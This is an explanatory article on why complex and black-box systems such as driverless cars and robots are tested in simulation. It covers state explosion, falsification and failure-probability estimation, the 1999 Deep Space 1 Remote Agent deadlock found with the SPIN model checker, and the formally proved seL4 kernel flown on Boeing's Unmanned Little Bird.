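# Why complex and black-box systems are tested in simulation when they cannot be formally verified

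## Review, proof and simulation: the basic ideas

Simulation-based testing means running a machine or its software in a computer-generated world and checking each run against a requirement. Engineers use it for systems whose failures can kill people or destroy property, such as driverless cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robots that work near people. It complements older methods, in which colleagues review the design, specialists prove theorems about it, and test crews try out the real machine. For a small enough piece of software, proof is the strongest of these methods because it covers every possible behaviour. Most driverless cars and robots are far too large to prove correct, or contain parts for which nobody has a mathematical description, so engineers now rely heavily on simulation.

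### The parts of the problem

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines terms that apply to all of these machines. The system under test is the software or machine that the engineers are examining. It takes in observations and returns actions. For example, a collision-avoidance program reads the position of an approaching aircraft and issues an instruction to climb. The environment is everything around the system, which for a car includes other traffic, pedestrians and weather. A state gives the value of every variable that matters in the system and its environment at one moment.

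A run is then a list of states, one per time step. Testers influence it through disturbances, the things they are free to vary: a gust, a driver who brakes, a wrong radar reading. If the system and the rules of the environment stay fixed, the disturbances settle everything else, and Corso and colleagues can write the whole simulator as one function,

$$s = f(x),$$

where $x$ is a sequence of disturbances and $s$ the sequence of states that follows from it.

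A requirement, written $\psi$, sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For two aircraft it might say that the horizontal separation $d_h$ and the vertical separation $d_v$ must never fall below 500 feet and 100 feet at the same moment:

$$\Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100),$$

where the box reads "always". This is a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens, and a single run in which the event does happen refutes it. A requirement that something good must eventually happen is harder to refute, since after any finite run the good event may still be on its way.

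Most such requirements concern the machine and its surroundings together. Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian too, so nobody can determine this by examining the car alone.

### What makes a box black

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is "not known or is too complex to explicitly reason about", a definition that covers rather different situations.

Sometimes a supplier withholds the source code, so a carmaker that buys a braking controller may receive only a program it can run. In a blog post on the survey, the Stanford AI Lab recommends search methods that need no internal access when an organisation does not want to expose how its system works. Such a system is a black box only to outsiders, since the supplier can read the code and could perhaps prove something about it.

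A large learned network is a black box even to its makers. Engineers can inspect every numerical weight and still not know why the network classifies one patch of pixels as a cyclist and another as a shadow. Specialists can prove properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this.

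Ordinary software can also become too large for anyone to reason about, even when everyone on the team may read the code. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, report that a premium car may contain 100 million lines of code spread over dozens of microprocessors. Engineers can understand each line by itself but cannot analyse how all of them behave together.

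It makes little difference to a tester which of these is the case, because only the inputs and outputs are useful, but the remedies differ. A contract or a law can give testers access to withheld code, but it doesn't help with a network whose weights are already available. If a program is too large to analyse as a whole, designers can sometimes split it into parts small enough to analyse separately.

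### Ways of gaining confidence

Review, or reading the design, is the oldest method. Teaching slides from ACM SIGSIM, the simulation group of the Association for Computing Machinery, recommend that someone other than the author do it, because developers commonly stop seeing their own mistakes. Review catches misunderstandings that no program would detect, such as a requirement that specifies the wrong thing. But it does not scale to large systems. A reviewer who managed 200 lines an hour would need about 250 working years to read the premium car's software, and even then would have followed only a small fraction of the ways the lines interact.

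Physical testing has the advantage of taking place in the real world, but it is slow and dangerous. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of a requirement that a car have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. One car driving nonstop would take 114 years to cover a million hours. A large fleet would take less time, but Leahy and colleagues point out that it would put unverified cars on the road for as long as it takes to collect the data.

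Formal methods use mathematics instead of trials. A model checker takes a model of the system and a requirement in logical notation, explores every reachable state, and returns either a certificate that the requirement holds or a run that breaks it. With a theorem prover, a person constructs a proof and the computer checks each step. Kapinski and colleagues list communication protocols, hardware drivers and selected components of car control code among the successes of formal methods. As of 2016, however, they found no mature tool that could handle a detailed industrial model that included physical behavior, such as the dynamics of an engine. A proof also applies only to the model, and Leahy and colleagues note that for complex systems engineers often verify an abstraction rather than the system itself. If the abstraction leaves out something that matters, the system can fail even though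 the proof is valid.

In a simulation, engineers can run the actual software, or something close to it, against an artificial environment as often as they like without endangering anyone. Logically, this is still testing, which Kapinski and colleagues distinguish from verification. Let $U$ be the set of all inputs the system may meet, which is usually infinite because speeds and distances vary continuously. Testing means checking that the requirement holds for each input in a finite subset $\hat{U} \subset U$, while verification means proving that it holds for every input in $U$. A finite number of points makes up a zero fraction of a continuous range, so "the system remains, almost everywhere, untested" however long the testing continues.

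(Usage varies. Leahy and colleagues apply "verification" to any process of establishing whether a system meets its requirements, simulated tests included. "Formal verification" is the unambiguous name for proof.)

Kapinski and colleagues also place the methods on a chart, which they describe as subjective, with scale along one axis and exhaustiveness along the other. No method on the chart is exhaustive and can also handle a large, detailed model. Simulation with hand-picked or random conditions handles models of any size but covers the least. Model checking and theorem proving cover everything but handle only small models. Falsification, an automated search for a run that breaks the requirement, falls in between. Like simulation, it makes only finitely many runs, but a program chooses them to range as widely as possible.

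The methods also differ in which of their results an engineer can trust. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania contrast simulation with set-based analysis, a formal method that computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If that region contains no failure, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the alarm may be false, because the region usually includes states that the system never enters. Simulation visits only reachable states, but not all of them. A failure it finds is therefore real, at least for the simulated machine, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

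### Counting states

Why proof runs out so early is a matter of multiplication. Model checking, as Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012), in *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, describe it, works on systems that have finitely many states or a finite abstraction, so engineers must first cut each continuous quantity into steps. The number of possible states is then the product of the number of values of each variable. If a system has $n$ components with $m$ states each, it has

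$$m \times m \times \dots \times m = m^n$$

states. Each added component multiplies the total by $m$. This is state-space explosion, which Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, a set of lecture slides, calls the number one problem in formal verification. Ten flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, and a modern model checker handles them easily. The first-level cache on one core of an Intel Core i7 processor has, by Tripakis's count, $2^{512{,}000}$ states. Written out, that number has more than 154,000 digits.

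Even a road scene with only ten vehicles has too many states to check one by one. Suppose each vehicle is described by four variables (position along the road, position across it, speed and heading), and each variable is divided into 100 values. One vehicle then has $100^4 = 10^8$ states, and ten vehicles have $100^{40} = 10^{80}$. A computer that checked a billion states per second could check about $3 \times 10^{16}$ in a year.

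| Vehicles | Variables | Possible states | Time at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $10^{8}$ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 8 | $10^{16}$ | 116 days |
| 3 | 12 | $10^{24}$ | 32 million years |
| 10 | 40 | $10^{80}$ | $3 \times 10^{63}$ years |

Faster hardware hardly matters here. A computer a hundred million times as fast could take on one more vehicle in the same time.

The figure of $10^{80}$ is an upper bound on the states a model checker would have to visit, because many combinations, such as two cars in the same spot, are unreachable. Model checkers can also shrink the state space or treat many states in one step. Tripakis considers the situation much better than it was 40 years earlier, though the problem remains unsolved. But the scene leaves out pedestrians, weather and everything in the memory of the car's own computer.

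It also includes no history, and many failures happen only after a particular sequence of events. Suppose each of the ten drivers can brake, hold speed or accelerate once a second. That gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations in any one second and about $10^{95}$ different histories over twenty seconds.

Model checkers often translate their question into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic form of this problem needs exponential time. The new algorithm would not make model checking faster in practice. Szeider showed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input.

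### What engineers ask of a simulator

Engineers who cannot check every state turn to narrower tasks, and Corso and colleagues define three. One is falsification, which means finding any disturbance sequence $x$ that breaks the requirement, so that $f(x) \notin \psi$. Drawing sequences at random works if failures are common, but if they are rare, the search program needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. It then steers towards runs that make this measure smaller. Engineers can replay and debug any failure it finds.

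It may also be an absurd one, in which ten drivers swerve at the same instant for no reason. Most-likely-failure analysis guards against this by asking for the failure with the highest probability:

$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi.$$

The function $p(x)$ gives the likelihood of each disturbance sequence in the real world. It belongs to the environment model, the part of the simulator that generates traffic, weather and sensor errors. Engineers build $p(x)$ from data or expert judgement.

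A regulator who has to decide whether to admit a vehicle wants a number, and failure-probability estimation supplies it. The quantity is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

the average, over sequences drawn according to $p$, of a variable that is 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not. Monte Carlo simulation estimates it in the obvious way, by drawing many runs at random and counting failures. Rare failures make this expensive: a system that fails once in a million runs has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million of them cleanly. A subtler weakness is that the answer is only as good as $p$. If the environment model makes some dangerous behaviour too rare, the estimate can come out too low, and further runs only make the wrong figure more precise.

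Since the number of possible tests is infinite, testers also need a rule for when to stop. Corso and colleagues describe several. Testers can stop when they are confident that $P_{\text{fail}}$ is below an agreed threshold, or when their runs fill the space of disturbances evenly enough, judged by the size of the largest gap that contains no run. They can also measure how much of the state space the runs have reached, but much of it may be unreachable, so coverage can stay low however long they continue.

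### The case for simulating

The usual argument for simulation is that the alternatives fall short. Review cannot cover all of a system's behaviours, proof does not scale or has no model to work on, and physical testing is slow or dangerous. Corso and colleagues, who develop black-box validation methods themselves, conclude that such validation "is often the only feasible option for large complex systems". The counting above supports this for whole vehicles in traffic, but not for every component. Proof may be quite practical for one controller inside a car even when it is hopeless for the whole car. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) teaches both approaches, covering falsification and failure probability first and then, according to Penguin Random House, formal methods within the same framework.

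Ruling out the other methods gives engineers a reason to use simulation, but it doesn't show that simulation is enough. Writing about their own practice at Toyota, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues found in *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* that simulation improves confidence in a design but is not rigorous enough to give guarantees. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe after a search finds no failure.

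Better search algorithms may reduce that doubt, but they can do little about the simulation gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and in the world. Leahy and colleagues write of "unknown unknowns", features of the environment that nobody anticipated at design time and so nobody could have modelled. A formal proof that rests on a model of the environment has the same limitation. Only contact with the real world can expose such omissions, and with a spacecraft or a driverless car, an accident may be what exposes them.

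## Deep Space 1: what a model checker found and why its model had to be small

The Remote Agent was an artificial intelligence program that controlled a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1, for about a day in May 1999. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had translated part of the program into a small model and run a model checker on it, which exposed several faults. In flight, the program stopped because of the same kind of fault in a part they had not modelled. Engineers inspected the software, tested it against simulators and checked it formally, and published the results of each method.

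### The program

Controllers normally fly a spacecraft by sending it detailed lists of timed commands. The Remote Agent accepted goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three components. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. The Executive carried out the schedule, breaking each task into commands. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, worked out what had failed and suggested repairs.

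The Executive ran many tasks at once, and they could conflict. One task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent this, each task had to use a shared lock table to reserve, or lock, every condition it wanted to bring about. A database recorded which conditions held on board. A daemon, a background process that sleeps until an event wakes it, compared the table with the database. If a locked condition had failed, the daemon was supposed to interrupt the tasks that relied on it.

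### The 1997 analysis

In April and May 1997 the Ames group checked this mechanism with SPIN, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work in detail. SPIN cannot read LISP, the language of the Executive, so the group had to model the mechanism in PROMELA, SPIN's own language. Holzmann's *Using SPIN* presents PROMELA as a way to describe processes that run concurrently and interact through messages or shared variables.

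The group cut about 3,000 lines of LISP to 500 lines of PROMELA by hand. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details and allowed only a few tasks and conditions, so that SPIN would have fewer states to search. This took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Checking the model took about one more week, and very little of that was computing time. A typical run explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, using no more than 20 seconds and 7 megabytes of memory.

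Most of the effort went into modelling the code by hand, at roughly 250 lines of LISP per person-week. At that rate, modelling the 100 million lines in a premium car would take about 8,000 person-years, and the resulting model would be far too large to check.

The group tested two requirements. One was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The other was that whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks that depend on it eventually stop:

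$$\Box(\text{broken} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{informed}),$$

where the diamond reads "eventually".

They found five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about failed conditions, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. (The paper's summary counts all five as concurrency errors, but according to its detailed account only four are.) In the lock-release error, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had foreseen such interruptions and protected all the surrounding code against them, but not the code that released the lock.

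Nobody proved that the 500-line model preserved every error in the original, so the group may have removed some errors along with the detail. All the errors they found were also in the LISP code. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) report in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* that one error exposed a major design flaw, and that, according to the Remote Agent's programmers, these errors would not have been found otherwise.

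### One missed signal, step by step

Of the three errors that broke the rule about failed conditions, the one in the daemon matters most for what happened later. Before going to sleep, the daemon had to check that nothing had changed while it was busy. Each kind of event had a counter that went up by one whenever the event occurred. The daemon went to sleep only if the counter equaled the value it had stored.

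Reduced to essentials, the daemon has two steps, *test* and *sleep*, and some other task has one, *signal*, which raises the counter and wakes the daemon if it is asleep. The scheduler, the part of the system that decides which process runs next, may switch between them after any step. An interleaving is one order in which the steps can happen. Here there are only three:

| Interleaving | Result |
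|---|---|
| signal, test | The counter has changed, so the daemon stays awake and checks the table again |
| test, sleep, signal | The signal wakes the daemon |
| test, signal, sleep | The daemon goes to sleep although a signal has arrived |

A model checker finds the bad case mechanically. It starts with the counter at 0 and the daemon about to test it, runs the daemon's test, and records that either process could run next. If the daemon runs first, it sleeps, the signal wakes it, and the requirement holds. The checker then returns to the point of choice and runs the other task first. The counter is now 1, but the daemon tested it when it was 0, so it still goes to sleep. If no further signal arrives, the failed condition goes undetected. This breaks the requirement, and the checker prints those three steps as evidence.

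A person reading the code can easily miss this fault. The test and the sleep are adjacent, and people tend to read a process from top to bottom as though nothing else were running. The counter makes the fault harder to see because the programmers added it to prevent missed signals, and it does so except between the test and the sleep. The remedy, which the Ames group suggested, is to enclose the test and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch to another process.

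With longer processes, nobody can list the interleavings by hand. Two processes with $a$ and $b$ steps have

$$\frac{(a+b)!}{a!\,b!}$$

of them, and three processes with $k$ steps each have $(3k)!/(k!)^3$.

| Steps in each process | Interleavings of two processes | Interleavings of three processes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 90 |
| 5 | 252 | 756,756 |
| 10 | 184,756 | $5.6 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 20 | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{26}$ |

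A model checker avoids running through all of these separately by storing the states it has visited. If two interleavings lead to the same state, whatever follows is the same for both, so the checker continues from there only once. Two processes of ten steps have 184,756 interleavings but only $11 \times 11 = 121$ combinations of positions. The saving shrinks when the variables take different values depending on the order of the steps, since each combination of values is a separate state. The method is very fast for small models. In *Reliable design of concurrent software*, from Dr. Dobb's, SPIN takes a fraction of a second to show that two processes can both enter a section of code meant for one at a time.

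### Ground tests and the deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent's official flight qualification relied on testing, and the 1997 analysis was only a feasibility study. Bernard and colleagues list testbeds ranging from ordinary workstations, which ran simulations up to 35 times faster than real time, to spare flight hardware, which ran in real time. The team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the hardware testbeds, so it did most of its testing on simulators that reproduced little more than the messages to and from the spacecraft and their delays. The team ran more than 300 tests on one such simulator and repeated them for six releases of the software.

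Through this testing, the team filed 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, most of them about bugs or requests for changes. But the planner's tests assumed that the spacecraft would turn in at most 20 minutes, when some turns took over an hour. This was one reason many planner problems surfaced only in the last four months, after the formal test programme had ended.

The experiment began on Monday 17 May 1999 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. At about 7 a.m. the next day, controllers noticed that the Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The Executive had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. By late Tuesday afternoon the team had traced the failure to a missing critical section in the Executive's code. One thread (a process within the program) had tested for a signal, found none and gone to sleep just after the signal arrived.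 The thread that had sent the signal was waiting for a reply, so each now waited for the other. This deadlock had the same form as the daemon's error of 1997.

*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a news release from JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission, called the timing error easy to fix permanently. The team quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent flew a new six-hour scenario without the patch and met its remaining objectives. During that run, a sensor message to the program was lost, which left it with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. This did no harm, but the team never determined why the message was lost.

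According to Bernard and colleagues, the two threads had run the same race thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. Havelund and colleagues put the system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed alone at more than 300 hours. Testing on this scale can still miss a rare fault. If the signal fell into the gap once in 100,000 exchanges, a tester who ran 5,000 exchanges would have a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the fault.

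More runs of the same kind might not have helped much. The testers varied the goals, the timing of simulated faults and the responses of the flight software, but they couldn't control the scheduler. Its choices depended on the operating system and on whatever else was running, which differed between the testbeds and the spacecraft. A search that varies everything except the scheduler's choices can miss the bug no matter how long it runs. If those choices had been included, a falsification program could have found the bug, though with no guarantee.

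### Inspection and model checking over a weekend

The Ames group heard about the failure on Tuesday and offered to help. On Friday the Remote Agent team gave the group the Executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged it to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group set itself a deadline of Monday, when the Remote Agent team would return from mission control.

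The group split into two teams. The first read the code on Friday afternoon and extracted about 700 lines that looked questionable, though it wasn't certain the error was among them. On Saturday it gave these lines to the second team and explained the data structures but not its suspicions. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code and about two hours abstracting a model, which was ready on Sunday morning. They wrote the model in Java and converted it into PROMELA with Java PathFinder, a translator the group had built after the laborious hand translation of 1997. SPIN reported a deadlock, the same one that had happened in flight.

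This was a success, but not quite a blind test. The group already knew that the failure involved a "handshaking" exchange between two processes. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from 1997, which they said greatly helped narrow the search. So the exercise doesn't show how SPIN would have performed on the whole Executive, or how readers would have done without the earlier analysis.

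Inspection and model checking worked together. Inspection reduced the program to a fragment small enough to model, which SPIN could not have done. The people reading the code only suspected an error, and the model checker turned that suspicion into a sequence of steps that anyone could follow. The developers had acknowledged the 1997 errors, but they still made the same mistake in code they wrote afterwards. The Ames group had neither the assignment nor the staff to keep checking as the program grew.

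### Ways to shrink the search, and where they fail

People spent three months of labour making the 1997 model small. Researchers have looked for ways to automate more of this work. Nejati, Abd. Ghani and colleagues (2017), in *Handling State Space Explosion in Component-Based Systems*, reviewed 114 publications and found that most methods aim to save memory, because a checker typically runs out of it first.

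**Symbolic representation** replaces a list of states with a formula that describes the whole set. For example, there are $2^{99}$ strings of 100 bits with an even number of ones, far too many to list, but a binary decision diagram, a kind of compressed decision tree, can represent the set with about 200 nodes. The checker uses the diagram for the current set of states to compute the diagram for every state one step later, and repeats this until no new states appear.

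How well this works depends on how regular the set is. The diagram can be tiny or enormous depending on the order in which it lists the variables, and some functions have no good order. For example, the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order. The method can therefore fail on a program that multiplies sensor readings, even if the program is fairly short.

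**Partial order reduction** avoids exploring every order of steps that do not affect each other. If one process updates a temperature log and another moves an antenna, the result is the same whichever goes first, so the checker explores only one order. For three fully independent processes of ten steps each, this cuts the combinations of positions from 1,331 to 31. SPIN used the technique in 1997.

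Partial-order reduction lets the checker skip interleavings that differ only in the order of independent steps. It doesn't help when processes share data, such as the lock table and the event counters, because the order can then matter and the checker has to try both orders. Concurrency errors also arise in shared data, so the interleavings that could cause them must still be searched. Nor does the technique reduce the number of states created by a single variable that can take many values.

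**Bounded checking** asks whether the system can fail within a fixed number of steps, $k$. Let $I$ describe the permitted starting states, $T$ a single step of the system and $B$ the bad states. The checker builds the formula

$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k) \wedge \big(B(s_0) \vee \dots \vee B(s_k)\big)$$

and hands it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, they spell out a failing run. Modern solvers learn from their failures: when a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a rule against repeating them. Thanks to this method, conflict-driven clause learning, they often handle very large formulas from practical problems.

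If the solver finds nothing, the engineer knows only that there is no failure within $k$ steps, and some failures can take far more steps to appear. A 32-bit counter that starts at zero and triggers an error when all its bits are one needs about 4.3 billion steps to reach the error, and the formula would need a copy of the whole system for each step. Engineers can sometimes add an inductive argument that no step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, but they may first have to find a stronger property for which the argument works.

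Abstraction with refinement automates part of what the Ames group did by hand. An event counter that could grow forever would have given SPIN infinitely many states, so in the weekend model the group made it count 0, 1, 2 and then start again. Nobody had justified this shortcut, and three signals in quick succession would return the counter to its old value, so the model could miss a change that the real program would detect.

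They later built a tool that handled the counters more carefully, replacing the numbers with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the value a task remembered still equalled the current count. When the counter goes up, "equal" becomes "not equal". If the two were already unequal, the tool may be unable to determine whether they now match, so the checker tries both possibilities. The resulting abstract program includes every behaviour of the original and perhaps some extra ones. A proof that nothing bad happens in it also holds for the original, but an alarm may be false.

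Refinement deals with the false alarms. A program replays the failing run on the detailed system, and if the run is impossible there, the program adds a fact to the abstraction to rule it out, then checks again. This works well when a few simple facts decide whether the requirement holds. When the requirement depends on complicated relations between many numbers, the abstraction may grow until it is as hard to check as the original system. For programs with infinitely many states, the process may never end.

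### How hard the problem is in theory

Each of these remedies fails on some systems, and complexity theory gives a reason to expect this. When all the states and transitions are listed, the time needed to check a safety property grows only in proportion to the length of the list. But software is written as a program, not a list of states, and a short program with $n$ bits of memory can have $2^n$ states.

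Deciding whether the system can ever reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete when the input is that compact description. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using polynomial memory, which means memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. "Complete" means that the question is as hard as any problem in the class. In principle, a checker needs only polynomial memory because it can follow a path while storing only the current state and a step count, and a theorem by Walter Savitch shows how to try all such paths within that limit. But every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved that this is unavoidable.

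PSPACE includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, and most theorists believe PSPACE is larger. Bounded checking is in NP as long as $k$ is not too large, because a computer can quickly verify a failing run of moderate length. Engineers can therefore use a SAT solver for it. Unbounded checking is probably harder, because the shortest failing run may be exponentially long.

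### What the 2026 refutation changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three variables each, some of them possibly negated. Theorists use the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are also hard.

OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 is faster than the hypothesis allowed. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, as

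$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Both results come with proofs that the Lean proof checker has verified.

We can no longer argue that bounded model checking must take exponential time on the grounds that 3-SAT does. Fortnow cautions that the conclusions theorists drew from the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other support.

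Very little has changed for an engineer with a program to check. The exponent in the new running time grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the saving at a million variables is about 3 per cent of the exponent. With $10^{80}$ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the exponent would still be about half of $n$. Szeider's calculation showed that the real algorithm does worse. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

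The result also doesn't reduce the number of states. A checker like SPIN visits states one by one and doesn't solve 3-SAT formulas. Translating its task into a 3-SAT formula can make the check slower. A system with 100 bits of memory has at most $2^{100}$ states, but unrolling it for 1,000 steps gives a formula with at least 100,000 variables. On the same generous assumptions as before, the new algorithm would need more than $2^{99{,}000}$ steps, so listing all the states would be far faster.

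Whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, known as the P versus NP question, remains open. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not improve on existing methods for other well-known NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Even a proof that P equals NP would not by itself make full model checking easy, since PSPACE might still be larger than P.

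Model checking also requires someone to write the formula. The Ames group could do this because they had the Executive's source code and could state in two sentences what it was supposed to do. For a car that recognises pedestrians by camera, an engineer would need a formula for $T$ that covers how people move and how light reaches the lens, and one for $B$ that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Nobody has either formula, so a faster SAT solver would not help.

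## The seL4 kernel on an unmanned helicopter: software that can be proved

The seL4 kernel, a complete operating-system kernel, is the best evidence that formal methods can scale. A group at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving it correct in 2009. Six years later, it was running on a helicopter that a team of professional hackers tried to take over.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can crash every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it small by moving device drivers and most other services into ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

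### How the proof connects a specification to C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code only ever does what a separate, simpler specification allows, a property called functional correctness. They used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. Unlike SPIN, it lets a person reason at once about all the states that share a property, so the number of states no longer limits the method.

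The group described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code, translated into Isabelle's logic. In the abstract specification, for example, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

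To connect two levels, the group defined a relation $R$ between abstract states $\sigma$ and the detailed states $s$ that represent them. They then proved, for every step that the detailed system can take, that

$$R(\sigma, s) \wedge (s \to s') \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma' : (\sigma \to \sigma') \wedge R(\sigma', s').$$

In words, if the two states match and the detailed system moves to $s'$, the abstract system has a permitted move to a state that matches $s'$. For the scheduler, this means that the thread found by the queue search is ready to run. Since every step keeps the two levels matched, a run of any length does too. This is called refinement. The group proved it between the C code and the executable specification, and between the executable and abstract specifications. Together, the two proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

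The group spent 80 per cent of the effort in linking the abstract and executable specifications on proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One invariant might state that in a certain list, each element's backward pointer leads to the element before it. Any function that writes to memory could break this, so the group had to check the whole kernel for each invariant.

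If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash, enter an infinite loop or follow a null pointer. This is true whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are faulty or malicious. Before the group began to verify the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in it. Verification exposed another 144. Many had simple causes, such as typing errors, but could still have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

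In 2009 the group had to assume that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the handling of caches and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues largely removed the compiler from this list by proving that the compiled functions match the C code, apart from a few that use special hardware instructions. They also proved that the kernel can stop programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission. By then the proofs and specifications ran to 480,000 lines.

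The group saw some of the proof's assumptions fail in practice. One development board frequently produced interrupts that were impossible under the formal model. The verified kernel also crashed when the group first tried a compiler with its own correctness proof, because their instructions for linking the program relied on the old compiler's behavior.

### Twenty person-years of proof

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only 6. Including its libraries, the 2009 proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C.

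Later changes to the kernel varied widely in the work they required. A system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. A new way for programs to reply to messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on the seL4-based operating system LionsOS, cites a finding from the seL4 proofs that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that holds, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take 1,100 person-years instead of 11. The LionsOS developers see this as a reason to build systems from modules. Ten modules, each with a specification as long as seL4's, would take 110 person-years, provided that the kernel stops them from interfering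 with one another.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) lists the size of proofs among the reasons formal methods have struggled to have practical impact. By contrast, an advocate's blog post, *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts seL4 at less than $400 per line, not counting the general tools, and says a comparable kernel without any proof was only two to three times cheaper. That premium seems modest for a kernel, which many products can share, but it would be harder to justify for software that changes every week.

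### The attack on Little Bird

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether such methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. According to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*, the project on aircraft had US$18 million for four and a half years. It worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carried a safety pilot during tests.

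The helicopter's flight computer controlled the aircraft, and its mission computer communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The helicopter flew successfully in July 2015 with seL4 on the mission computer, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers also rewrote critical functions in Ivory, a language that rules out many memory errors, and used a model checker to verify the rules for which ground station may control the aircraft.

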